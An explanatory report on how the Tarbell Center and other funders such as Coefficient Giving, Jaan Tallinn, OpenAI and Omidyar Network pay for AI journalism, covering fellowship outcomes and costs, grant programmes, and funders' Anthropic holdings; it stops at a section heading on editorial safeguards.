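Tarbell's residencies are for established writers who need time more than training. They fund long investigations, the study of AI and planning for new ventures. The first two residents began in 2024. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at the New York Times, spent six months researching AI and considering future projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, used his residency to develop Transformer. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at the technology site Rest of World,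 started a residency in 2025 and covered AI in China.

The scheme had only three residents by September 2025, making it much smaller than the fellowship. Tarbell planned to support eight senior journalists a year by 2027, for six to 12 months each. It would be hard to judge the scheme by counting articles, because its first residents used their time very differently. Popper's six months may have been most useful to the reporters he later edited.

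### Reporting grants

Tarbell's reporting grants suit people who can't leave a job or move to another city. They pay for original work in established outlets, and the maximum rose from $15,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026. In the round that closed on July 12, Tarbell wanted stories on six subjects, which Roush (2026) listed in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*:

- the conduct of the companies building the most advanced AI
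- AI policy and politics
- explanation and analysis
- governments' and armed forces' use of AI
- effects on work
- developments in China

An earlier version of the scheme had a separate category for present and future harms from AI, with examples ranging from racial bias to biological weapons. Applicants were also welcome to propose ideas that fitted none of the categories. In 2026, a reporter investigating a biased welfare system could still apply under the category for government use of AI, but would have to present the story as one about the government.

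Applicants don't need to have sold the story first, but in the 2025 round they had to produce a letter of interest from an editor before Tarbell would release any money, according to *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*, a notice from the Global Forum for Media Development. The outlet also had to be able to accept grant-funded work. A letter of interest isn't a promise to publish, so an editor could still reject an investigation after a freelancer had spent months on it. The grant would at least have paid for some of that time, which a newsroom's fee for a rejected story rarely does.

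By September 2025 the scheme had supported more than 25 projects. In one, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico investigated efforts by Anduril, an American defence company, to sell AI weapons in Britain. Another was MIT Technology Review's series on how much energy AI uses. Around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, Le Monde published an article explaining how researchers test the safety of AI models.

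Tarbell planned to double the annual budget for these grants from $400,000 in 2025 to $800,000 in 2026, enough for 40 projects at the maximum amount. That budget is still small compared with the $10 million that Tarbell intends to give newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027, under a programme Roush reported in October.

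## What happens to fellows afterwards, and is the career worth choosing?

In September 2025 Tarbell told potential donors on Manifund that 42 percent of the people who had completed its fellowship full-time had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had taken what Tarbell called "impactful roles outside of journalism", or had stayed at their host newsrooms for another 12 months at Tarbell's expense.

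### Where former fellows work

The 42 percent probably describes five people. Only the first two groups of fellows had finished by then, and each had seven members. With 14 people or fewer, only five out of 12 rounds to 42 percent, which would mean that two fellows hadn't taken part full-time. One more job would have raised the figure to 50 percent.

Tarbell used a fairly strict definition of success. It left out freelancers and anyone whose extension it was paying for, so the share of former fellows still working as journalists must have been higher. Other programmes count any job in journalism. Report for America has placed reporters in American local newsrooms since 2018, and 82 percent of its alumni still work in journalism, according to its *2025 Impact Report*. Two-thirds of graduates from the Newmark Graduate School of Journalism in New York do, according to the school's *Alumni Update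 2*. These broader definitions could explain the whole gap between their figures and Tarbell's. All three organisations have a reason to present their results well, because they need donors or applicants.

The 16 fellows who started in 2025 would be a better test, since they outnumber the first two groups combined. Their placements were due to end in May 2026, according to Tarbell's call for applicants, but no figures on their later jobs appear to be public.

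One way to check Tarbell's results would be to look up every fellow in one group and record whether each now has a newsroom job, freelances, works in policy or advocacy, works for an AI company, or can't be traced. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Tarbell's appeal to donors named only six fellows, including Harry Booth, who is now on Time's AI team, but an organisation raising money has an incentive to name the people who did best.

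Even a complete count would have limits. Online profiles go out of date, and "freelance" can describe someone with steady commissions or no work. From the outside, a Tarbell-funded extension looks the same as a staff job. A post at Transformer involves real reporting, but Tarbell owns the publication, so the job wouldn't show that other newsrooms want to hire former fellows. In a group of seven, failing to trace two people could leave the share in newsrooms anywhere from 43 to 71 percent.

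Donors and editors may also disagree about which outcomes are good. If a fellow left The Guardian for an AI policy institute, she would advance Open Philanthropy's aim of getting more people to work on catastrophic risks, but her editor would lose a trained reporter.

### Would they have covered AI anyway?

Tarbell chooses people who are likely to do well without its help. *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an employee's post meant to attract job applicants, mentions vetting more than 2,000 fellowship applications. If those were all for one round with 20 places, Tarbell accepted at most one applicant in 100. Some fellows would surely have reached the AI beat by another route, as Karen Hao and Jasmine Sun did.

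The fellowship probably makes the most difference to specialists who have never worked in a newsroom. An editor might hesitate to pay a policy researcher with no published reporting, but accept the same person free for nine months. A senior fellow with seven years' experience could more easily have found a reporting job without it, though perhaps not one covering AI.

Tarbell could measure the difference the fellowship makes by tracking candidates who narrowly missed out. Each year, some presumably do well in the work test and interviews but don't get a placement, and Tarbell could compare their jobs two years later with those of the fellows. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because editors may have picked the stronger candidates, and with only about 20 fellows a year, a clear result would take several rounds. It would still be much more informative than a percentage based on five people.

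It would also help to know how often host newsrooms took over a fellow's pay, but there appears to be no public record of this. Booth's job suggests that Time valued having him. Donors have paid for at least some of the longer stays. A $575,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to Training for Good included money to extend one fellow's stay, and the Tarbell Center still offers the possibility of an additional year. If hosts had to find half of the second year's salary, it would be clearer whether they wanted the reporter or just wanted to save money. Report for America helps its host newsrooms raise money, and reports that they have generated or sustained $60 million in revenue with its support.

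### What each fellow costs

Tarbell doesn't appear to publish a cost per fellow, but its grants and stipends allow a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy described its $575,000 grant as support for a fellowship on emerging technologies, especially AI, which matches the 2024 round. If the grant covered the full cost of that year's seven fellows, each cost about $82,000. Tarbell planned a $50,000 stipend for 2024, which would leave about $32,000 per fellow for selection, training, travel and staff.

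The true cost could be lower than this estimate because the grant also supported Training for Good's general costs and one fellow's extension. It could be higher if other donors also contributed.

Stipends have risen a lot since then. If Tarbell takes 15 ordinary fellows and five senior ones in 2027–28, the mix it planned for 2026, and pays everyone the midpoint of the advertised range, the average stipend would be about $104,000. Adding the same $32,000 for other costs brings the total to $136,000 per fellow. The total would be $117,000 if Tarbell paid everyone the minimum and $156,000 if it paid the maximum. These figures assume host newsrooms contribute nothing, and they leave out payroll taxes and any rise in other costs since 2024.

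The cost per fellow still reporting depends on how many stay. The table uses Tarbell's 42 percent and, as more optimistic guesses, the shares from the Newmark school and Report for America.

| Share still reporting | Cost per remaining reporter, 2024 round | Cost per remaining reporter, 2027–28 round |
|---|---|---|
| 42 percent | $195,000 | $324,000 |
| Two-thirds | $123,000 | $204,000 |
| 82 percent | $100,000 | $166,000 |

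If half of those reporters would have covered AI anyway, each additional reporter costs twice as much, or about $650,000 in the least favourable case.

But the money also buys nine months of reporting from every fellow, including those who later leave. A newsroom paying $90,000 a year, the minimum in the Washington Post's recent job notice, would spend $67,500 on nine months of a reporter's work, about half of the $136,000. A donor who cares mostly about stories could instead spend $120,000 on six of Tarbell's reporting grants at their 2026 maximum of $20,000, though a grant for one story does less to prepare a reporter for the next one.

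### What outside assessors think

Marius Hobbhahn had the most direct experience of the fellows' work, because several had contacted him for articles. He wrote on Manifund that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but frequently asked better questions and wrote better stories. He also thought they cared more about accuracy than attention-grabbing headlines. As a source, he could judge whether a fellow had understood his research, but he was less able to judge how fellows would investigate a company that refused to talk.

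Hobbhahn recommended his $10,000 donation as a regrantor, someone who distributes money through Manifund. His account there shows a $100,000 deposit and several gifts to technical research on testing AI models. He works in the field that fellows write about, so he benefits when reporters understand it.

Marcus Abramovitch gave $7,500 after speaking to Tarbell's founder, Cillian Crosson, for about an hour and a half. A couple of people had praised Tarbell's reporters to him. He also called Hobbhahn's recommendation a great sign, so his endorsement and Hobbhahn's are not fully independent.

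The estimates above give some support to Abramovitch's worry about Tarbell's fast growth and its costs. The cost per fellow may rise by about two-thirds between the 2024 and 2027–28 rounds, and nobody has yet shown that results have improved by as much. Higher pay may attract better reporters and help them stay, but those effects would take a few years to appear.

Tarbell no longer has either man's money. In September 2026 it returned all $28,650 it had raised on Manifund, because the site had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

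Zvi Mowshowitz shares many donors' concern about AI but isn't among the 11 funders of Tarbell listed in Manifund's grants database. In his review of Tarbell, he doubted that the field needed more investment and wondered whether people entering it even needed fellowships. But he also noted that a small amount of money could help someone get started, and that Tarbell had sponsored at least one person who went on to do good work. He rated Tarbell's need for funding as high and said he would be fine with giving it a good deal more.

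None of these assessors had to decide whether to hire a fellow when the free placement ended. An editor who had made that decision and didn't expect another fellow would be a valuable source.

### The case for journalism as a way to reduce AI risk

Tarbell tells donors that reporters can help fill gaps in the oversight of AI. If no law enforces AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, a reporter may be the only outsider checking whether the companies keep them. Reporters can also expose lobbying that voters wouldn't otherwise see. And a reporter who understands the technology may recognise that an incident a less prepared colleague would treat as a curiosity is an early warning of something worse. Tarbell wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands AI's large-scale risks, and thinks AI deserves at least as much urgency as climate change.

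The careers charity 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, is more cautious. In *Journalism*, it recommends the career only "sometimes", for people who suit it especially well. Its main argument for the career is that one reporter can reach many people, a few of whom may have the power to act. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, told the charity in 2019 that her typical story got 15,000 to 20,000 readers. Some got only 2,000, but she thought even that could be worthwhile if the right person was among them.

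The examples are most convincing when somebody acted soon after a story appeared, as OpenAI did after Vox exposed its non-disclosure agreements. *The case for journalism on AI* reports that a cloud computing company cut ties with an image-generating platform after 404 Media investigated it. It also suggests that Euractiv's coverage helped keep general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, within the European Union's AI Act. That claim is much harder to test, because many other people were trying to influence the same negotiations.

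80,000 Hours says it struggled to find systematic studies of journalism's effects. The one it cites is a white paper on ProPublica that the Gates Foundation funded. Otherwise it relies on well-known cases, which are a poor guide to what a typical reporter achieves because they leave out stories that changed nothing.

Some of those cases aren't arguments for becoming a reporter. Zeynep Tufekci called for mask-wearing in a March 2020 opinion article, which one American health official described as the tipping point for his agency. Elizabeth Warren was a law professor when she proposed a consumer finance agency in the journal *Democracy*. An AI researcher with one important thing to tell the public could also write a single article and keep her job.

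Journalism can also do harm. The charity's example is a 2002 New York Times story about Iraq's supposed search for nuclear bomb parts, which relied heavily on anonymous officials and helped make the case for war. Some people worry that articles about impressive new AI systems could encourage companies or governments to race one another. A reporter can't always avoid this, because readers need to know what AI can do to understand the danger.

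Tarbell and 80,000 Hours seem to disagree about who should move into journalism. The Tarbell employee cited grantmakers' preference for one more AI journalist over one more researcher. 80,000 Hours says people with technical skills relevant to the world's most pressing problems can probably do more good outside journalism, though parts of its advice are older, with job figures from 2021. The grantmakers were judging where the next recruit was needed most, while 80,000 Hours was advising individuals. Both could be right if good AI reporters are scarce and most good researchers would make mediocre reporters.

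The shortage may also have eased. In the weeks of coverage after Jacob Coxon's resignation, a reporter who could obtain an AI company's unpublished test results would have added far more than one who wrote another article repeating his warning. The value of an extra reporter therefore depends on whether she can find stories her competitors would miss, which a beginner can't know in advance.

### The jobs at the end of it

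If Tarbell keeps to its planned size, about 20 fellows will finish each May and look for work. Time, the New York Times and The Atlantic announced about seven hires from August to November 2026. At that rate they would make about 21 a year, barely enough for one group of fellows, and several of those seven jobs went to established reporters. Smaller outlets hire too, but fellows must also compete with experienced technology reporters laid off that year.

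Fellows who find jobs may not keep them long. Report for America's *Insights* (2025) describes a study of current and former journalists in which 46 percent weren't confident about the profession's future and another 36 percent were unsure. Even those still in journalism worried about low pay and burnout.

New reporters also have less freedom than the case for the career implies. Editors usually assign their stories and often write the headlines, which reach many more people than the articles do. According to 80,000 Hours, it can take several years to earn real choice over subjects. Someone who enters journalism to investigate catastrophic risk may spend much of that time on product launches and funding rounds. A fellowship shortens the wait by putting a beginner on the AI beat, but she could lose that advantage if her next job is on a general business desk.

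A beginner can freelance alongside another job to find out whether she enjoys the work, which is less risky than committing to the career. 80,000 Hours points out that former journalists can use their skills in communications, research, policy and advocacy. It also warns that articles stay online permanently, so a public stance on a divisive subject could rule out some later jobs.

### Reporting and campaigning

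Some of the reasons people give for choosing this career sound like reasons to become a campaigner. In its call for the 2026 fellowship, Tarbell wrote that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" as well as hold AI companies accountable. 80,000 Hours especially favours journalism that introduces people to the ideas of effective altruism. A newsroom editor would expect a reporter to examine a policy proposal or a movement, including its weaknesses, whether or not the coverage wins it support.

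It's reasonable for reporters to care about their subject. Many climate reporters worry about climate change, and nobody expects a crime reporter to be neutral about murder. 80,000 Hours suggests looking for stories that are important, neglected and about problems people could solve. The first two tests are close to ordinary news judgement. The third needs more care, because the public should hear about a serious failure even when there's no obvious remedy. The charity accepts that some stories deserve coverage without passing every test.

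The job is harder when the evidence hurts a cause the reporter supports. Suppose she learns that a safety group has exaggerated a test result to make a model look more dangerous. Publishing the story could make it harder to pass a law she supports. If she holds it back for that reason, she is campaigning, and readers who later find out will have grounds to doubt the rest of her work. She would also lose most of her value to the AI safety movement, which already has plenty of advocates and gains more from a reporter whom sceptics believe.

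The career therefore makes most sense for someone who writes quickly, can cope with a few insecure years and would still find AI worth covering if the danger turned out to be smaller than she feared. Someone who mainly wants a particular law passed would do better at an organisation that campaigns for it. A researcher making good progress on AI safety can probably help more by staying in research and answering reporters' calls.

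## Who pays for reporting on AI, and how does the money reach newsrooms?

Most of the money behind the Tarbell Fellowship comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2011 they launched a foundation, Good Ventures, to give that fortune away. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began as the organisation that handled the foundation's donations (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Coefficient makes grants to the Tarbell Center, which pays fellows while they work at newsrooms such as The Guardian.

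### Who decides at each step

Coefficient decides whether Tarbell gets a grant, how large it is and what it is for. A grant to Tarbell also sets the subject, since Tarbell now pays only for journalism about AI. Tarbell then chooses the candidates, and the host newsroom's editors control a fellow's work once she arrives. The editors can turn down any story the fellow suggests, but they can't use the money to hire a reporter for another beat, such as the courts.

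Tarbell has more say over individual stories when it awards reporting grants, because applicants describe the story before they get the money. Creative Writing News, a website for writers, names five journalists on the panel that assesses those applications: Casey Newton, Timothy B. Lee, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, Sharon Weinberger of the Wall Street Journal and Scott Rosenberg, a former technology editor at Axios. At least three have other ties to Tarbell. Hashim works there, Newton's and Lee's newsletters were on its list of hosts for 2025, and Newton's new show has since received a Tarbell grant. So few people specialise in AI reporting that Tarbell might struggle to find five experts with no such ties. Still, an applicant who wanted to investigate Tarbell's donors might reasonably wonder how the panel would react.

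Some donors pay reporters directly. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with his wife, Pam, chooses and pays its own reporters in residence, and outside editors decide whether to buy their stories. OpenAI mostly works through journalism nonprofits, which choose the newsrooms that receive its money.

### Where Tarbell's income comes from

Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, records 17 grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. They come to $25,993,457.

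| Funder | Number of grants | Total given | Share of Tarbell's recorded income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23.1 million | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2.11 million | 8.1% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,000 | 2.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven small donors | 7 | $39,000 | 0.2% |

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His latest grant to Tarbell, in September 2026, was $807,000 for general support, which Tarbell can spend as it chooses. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. It is often mentioned in debates about AI policy, but it has supplied less than 0.6% of the money Tarbell received.

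Tarbell could carry on much as before without Tallinn's support, but if Coefficient withdrew, it would have to shrink drastically or find another very large donor. It has made some effort to spread the risk. In 2025 it advertised on Manifund an offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to match up to $200,000 in donations. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the donors there, objected that effective altruists shouldn't try very hard to raise money from outside Open Philanthropy, and that matching campaigns were a "tragedy of the commons", in which each charity gains at the expense of the others. He may be right from a donor's point of view, since a dollar that goes to Tarbell can't go to another charity. But an editor deciding whether to accept a fellow would probably prefer Tarbell to have many donors and be able to withstand the loss of any one of them.

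Trace's total still includes six gifts, worth $28,650 altogether, that Tarbell received through Manifund and returned in September 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, also lists seven donors missing from Trace, including the Casey and Family Foundation, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants, but it gives no amounts. Tarbell's actual income is therefore probably a little above $26.0 million, and Coefficient's share a little below 89 percent.

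### Why other totals are lower

A search of Coefficient's grant records for "Tarbell" is likely to miss some of the early money, because it went to Training for Good, the fellowship's first parent organisation. Longterm Wiki reproduces the record of one such grant, for $999,000, which paid for the fellowship, Training for Good's general costs and one fellow to stay longer. A careful researcher could count all or only part of it as Tarbell's income.

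According to the same record, the foundation changed the amount in February 2025. The record's wording closely matches the description of the $575,000 grant to Training for Good, so this is probably the same grant after an increase of $424,000. An article that used the original figure would have been correct when published but too low a few months later. The estimate that each fellow in the 2024 round cost about $82,000 is also based on the smaller sum. If all of the $999,000 was spent on the same seven fellows, each cost about $143,000.

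The date of an article matters even more. Coefficient's five grants average $4.6 million, so at least one must have been far larger than the early grant to Training for Good. The scale on Trace's chart of grants by year runs to $20 million, which suggests most of the money arrived in a single year. That was probably 2026, since Tarbell was still asking donors in September 2025 for an extra $6.4 million to carry out its plans for the following year. Reports from 2025 could hardly have included grants nobody had announced. A large grant may also cover several years, so Tarbell may not have spent, or even received, all of the money.

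Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the center gave about $400,000 over four years before the pledge, largely through programmes for early-career journalists and individual projects. That total can't include the fellowship, because 16 fellows at $50,000 each would have cost $800,000 in 2025 alone. It looks low even for reporting grants, because Tarbell told donors that it was distributing about that much in one year. The article, which an AI system drafted and an editor revised, may present an annual budget as a four-year total.

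### The $10 million fund

In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell planned to start making institutional grants with a $500,000 pilot in 2026, supporting newsrooms, specialist sections and new outlets. In October 2026 it announced that it would distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first two awards totaled $730,000, more than the budget for the entire pilot.

Most grants from the fund will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell may give several million dollars to a few projects. Tarbell's reporting grants are capped at $20,000, which might pay a freelancer for a few months. A $500,000 grant could pay for a small investigative team for a year. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, argued that strong coverage depends partly on newsrooms having their own resources. He also expects the fund to let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives.

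The money can go to new teams and investigative units at existing outlets, or to new media companies and series. Roush lists the subjects Tarbell wants to support:

- accountability reporting on the companies building the most advanced AI
- lobbying and campaign finance
- AI policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union
- incidents involving AI
- basic explanation and analysis
- AI's potential to transform society
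- developments in China
- effects on jobs

The list is broad enough for a newsroom that thinks AI will do more good than harm, because the sixth subject could cover medical breakthroughs as well as disasters. Unlike the reporting grants, the fund has no category for government and military use of AI, so a team investigating autonomous weapons would have to apply under another category.

The largest award so far is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, the video show by Kevin Roose and Newton. The two hosts own the company behind the show, so the grant supports a private business that also earns money from advertising, although some articles describe it as a grant to an NPR project. The grant may be sensible, since a new show has to pay producers before it has many viewers, but Tarbell is also helping two journalists build something they could later sell.

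NPR gets $250,000 for its Power and Influence team. According to Tani, the funding will help the team cover more of the ways AI affects politics, money and power. That amount would pay about two reporters for a year at the salaries the Washington Post recently advertised, before benefits and travel. The team already existed, so NPR can assign the new work to editors who know how to investigate lobbyists.

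If each donor's share of these awards matched its share of Tarbell's total income, about $427,000 of the *Machine Gods* grant came from Coefficient. The true figure could be anywhere from nothing to the full $480,000, because donors often give money for a particular programme. Whatever the figure, NPR's accounts might list only Tarbell.

Newsrooms have until December 11, 2026 to apply in the current round. About $9.3 million is left, enough for 18 grants even if each were $500,000. To meet its target, Tarbell would have to give away roughly $700,000 a month until the end of 2027. It isn't clear who will make the final choices, or whether the panel that assesses reporting grants will be involved. Spending the money well at that pace will be hard, because few newsrooms have an experienced AI editor who could run a new team.

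### Who owns and funds Transformer

Tarbell publishes Transformer, the newsletter about AI policy and AI companies that grew out of Hashim's residency. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Tarbell called Transformer "our in-house publication". The newsletter had more than 6,000 subscribers at the time, and Tarbell wanted it to reach at least 40,000, with a staff of five and several issues a week.

A Tarbell fellow at Bloomberg works for editors whose employer doesn't depend on Tarbell. Transformer's editor works for Tarbell itself, which donors fund. No outside news organisation is involved, so any protection from donor influence has to come from Tarbell's own rules. Transformer doesn't appear to publish separate accounts, but if its budget comes from the same mix of donors as the rest of Tarbell's, Coefficient pays for almost nine-tenths of it.

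The newsletter also covers its funders. Its article on donations from Anthropic's employees discussed Coefficient at length and called it the biggest current player among the organisations that might receive or direct that money. A writer there may know the subject better than almost any other reporter, but readers still need to know about the funding.

Tarbell says Transformer is for decision-makers in government and industry. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, commenting on the fundraising page, valued it as critical infrastructure "for the community", presumably meaning people working on AI safety. It can serve both groups, though a civil servant with no interest in the AI safety movement may want different stories from someone who belongs to it.

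### Omidyar Network and the Pulitzer Center's donors

Omidyar Network's nine reporters in residence for 2026 received $50,000 each, including travel, or $450,000 in total. Its Tech Journalism Fund also pays for individual projects. Both programmes cover technology more widely than Tarbell does, so some of the money goes to stories in which AI plays only a small part, such as those on competition or working conditions.

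Omidyar Network also supports the Pulitzer Center's AI work, as do the MacArthur and Ford foundations. The center's nine current AI fellows can receive up to $25,000 each, so their stipends total at most $225,000, half the cost of Omidyar's residency. That total excludes mentors, staff and the Ford-funded courses meant for 1,000 journalists. There doesn't appear to be a public list of the center's AI donors and how much each has given, so its funding is harder to examine than Tarbell's.

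The same three foundations belong to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten philanthropies that also includes Mozilla and the Packard Foundation. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes plans for a further $10 million, open to organisations working on AI and the public interest. This money is for many kinds of AI projects, so not all of it supports journalism. But the sums show that the donors most concerned with AI's present effects have enough money to match Tarbell's new fund.

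### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI is the largest corporate donor to American journalism, according to Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, estimates that American newsrooms have received $25 million in cash from the company in the last few years, nearly as much as Tarbell's entire recorded income. The estimate covers OpenAI's People First AI Fund and the money it gives through the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that supports local newsrooms, but leaves out several large one-off gifts. Lenfest and the American Journalism Project have both hired Tofel as a consultant.

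OpenAI's new $10 million for Lenfest is half cash and half credits for OpenAI products. Microsoft matched OpenAI's contribution when the programme began in 2024 but hasn't decided whether to renew its support after 2027. Abu-Fadel reports that the programme has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 news organisations for two years each. At The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of these engineers built Dewey, a chatbot that searches the paper's archive back to the 1970s, and two other newsrooms have since adapted it. The Inquirer also used AI to process more than 270,000 old photographs at about five cents each. Lenfest won't fund newsrooms that mainly want to replace reporters and writers with AI.

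OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in 2023. It has now promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Under the first agreement, the project made grants to 31 of the more than 50 local news organisations it supports. The recipients built tools for fundraising, translation, data analysis and public information. Translating stories cheaply may help a small newsroom reach people no other outlet serves, though it produces no reporting about AI.

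Product credits are worth less to a newsroom than the same amount in cash, because it can't use them to pay reporters or printing bills. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they encourage newsrooms to build their systems around its models. When the credits run out, the Inquirer will have to pay for its chatbot or find another supplier.

OpenAI has paid for reporting as well as tools in at least one case. Its 2025 agreement with Axios helped Axios start local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Axios disclosed the agreement in a story about the American Journalism Project and said it keeps its editorial independence. The newsletters cover their cities, not AI in particular. None of OpenAI's best-known gifts is specifically for investigating AI companies.

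Tom Rubin, who oversees OpenAI's work on intellectual property and content, told Axios that the partnerships serve the company's mission by showing that its technology can benefit society. Tofel thinks OpenAI regards them as marketing, and perhaps as a way to weaken demands for regulation. Both men could be right, because a tool that helps a newspaper also advertises the company that made it. Tofel also points out that OpenAI is fighting news organisations in court over its use of their articles. He doesn't want newsrooms to refuse the money, but he wants those that accept it to spend more on holding AI companies to account, and to expect the gifts to stop one day, as Facebook's support for news did.

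The sums are small for OpenAI. According to Tofel, the company has given newsrooms about as much through Lenfest as it spent trying to influence one congressional primary in Manhattan. Anthropic had not become a significant corporate donor to newsrooms by October 2026.

### What the funders own

Several people and foundations that pay for AI reporting have invested in Anthropic, and stakes that were modest a few years ago are now worth a great deal. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record for a new listing.

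Tallinn has the clearest personal interest. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, approached him in early 2021 while looking for the company's first investors. Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) put his assets at €15.5 billion on the day of the listing, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev (2026) attributes most of his wealth to Anthropic. His $2.1 million for Tarbell is about one eight-thousandth of that fortune, so even a tiny change in Anthropic's share price affects his finances far more than his donations to journalism do.

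Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report in which a spokesman for the couple declined to name the nonprofit. Public information therefore doesn't reveal whether money from those shares could one day reach Tarbell through Coefficient.

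Giving up the personal profit removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A weaker one remains, because a higher share price would give the nonprofit more to spend, presumably on causes the couple care about. In public, though, Moskovitz doesn't sound like an investor promoting his shares. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and he called on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down, which could greatly reduce the value of the stake.

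Funders more concerned with AI's present harms have invested in Anthropic too. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation had bought shares from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had been an early investor in Anthropic. Omidyar paid $1.5 million, Ford $5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. ImpactAlpha, which covers investing for social good, disclosed in the same article that Ford is one of its investors.

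Omidyar Network put the number of shares at just under 50,000, while ImpactAlpha reported just under 250,000. The smaller number is probably Omidyar's own purchase and the larger one the total for all three foundations, because both work out at about $30 a share. Omidyar Network said it hoped investors who shared Anthropic's stated aims would help the company keep its focus on safety. The three foundations bought less than 1 percent of the shares FTX was selling, so they could have had very little influence. If they have kept the shares, their stake is probably worth many times what they paid.

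These funders' beliefs about AI are a much more plausible reason for their grants to journalism than financial gain. An investor in Anthropic could gain from favourable stories about the company or damaging ones about OpenAI, but a news story is an unreliable way to move the price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and the grants are tiny compared with the value of the larger stakes. Readers still need to know about the holdings to judge the funders' motives for themselves.

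The table brings together the main payers. The figures for OpenAI cover only its gifts to the two nonprofits named.

| Payer | Sum | What it pays for | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million to Tarbell, 2022–26 | Tarbell's work, including the fellowship | Its main donors invested early in Anthropic; an unnamed nonprofit now holds their stake |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million to Tarbell | Tarbell's work; latest grant was for general support | Most of his €15.5 billion in assets is in Anthropic |
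| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 to Tarbell | Tarbell's work | Campaigns for limits on advanced AI |
| Tarbell Center | $480,000 to *Machine Gods* and $250,000 to NPR | A show about AI; reporting on AI, politics and money | Gets about 89% of its income from Coefficient |
| Omidyar Network | About $450,000 for its 2026 residents | Freelance reporting on technology | Paid $1.5 million for Anthropic shares in 2024 |
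| Ford Foundation | No public total found | AI training for journalists at the Pulitzer Center | Paid $5 million for Anthropic shares in 2024 |
| OpenAI | $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits to Lenfest, September 2026 | AI engineers and tools in newsrooms | Sells AI products to newsrooms that also report on it |
| OpenAI | $10 million in cash and $8 million in credits to the American Journalism Project, since 2023 | Grants and AI tools for local newsrooms | Same as above |

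### The donors who may come next

Anthropic's listing could produce far larger donations than any in the table. The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion. Many employees also want to donate, but most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

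None of that money is promised to journalism, and the value of the shares could fall before anyone gives them away. But one-thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, more than four times what Trace records for Tarbell since 2022. Tofel worries less about gifts from newly rich individuals than about gifts from companies, because there will be many individual donors and they will want different things. If dozens of them supported Tarbell, it would depend less on Coefficient. However, if most of the new donors worked at Anthropic, nearly all the money available for AI reporting, including investigations of the company, could come from people who had grown rich from its shares.

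## What rules are meant to protect editorial independence?

A funder could affect AI coverage in four ways. The crudest is a direct order, for example if a foundation officer told an editor to drop an investigation into a company whose shares the foundation owns. Such orders are risky because one leaked email could discredit both the donor and the newsroom. Drawing on 74 interviews with journalists and foundation staff, media researcher Martin Scott wrote for GIJN, a network of investigative newsrooms, that interfering generally goes against a foundation's own interests.

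The funder can also influence coverage by choosing the reporters. An intermediary that picked only people who already feared an AI catastrophe could give them complete editorial freedom and still get coverage that reflected that fear. The funder can also influence the choice of subjects, since a newsroom that needs money will propose stories the funder wants to support. Editors can censor themselves without the funder doing anything. An editor who hopes to keep a funded reporter for another year might turn down a critical story about a donor and sincerely believe she rejected it because it was dull.

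### What each safeguard can prevent

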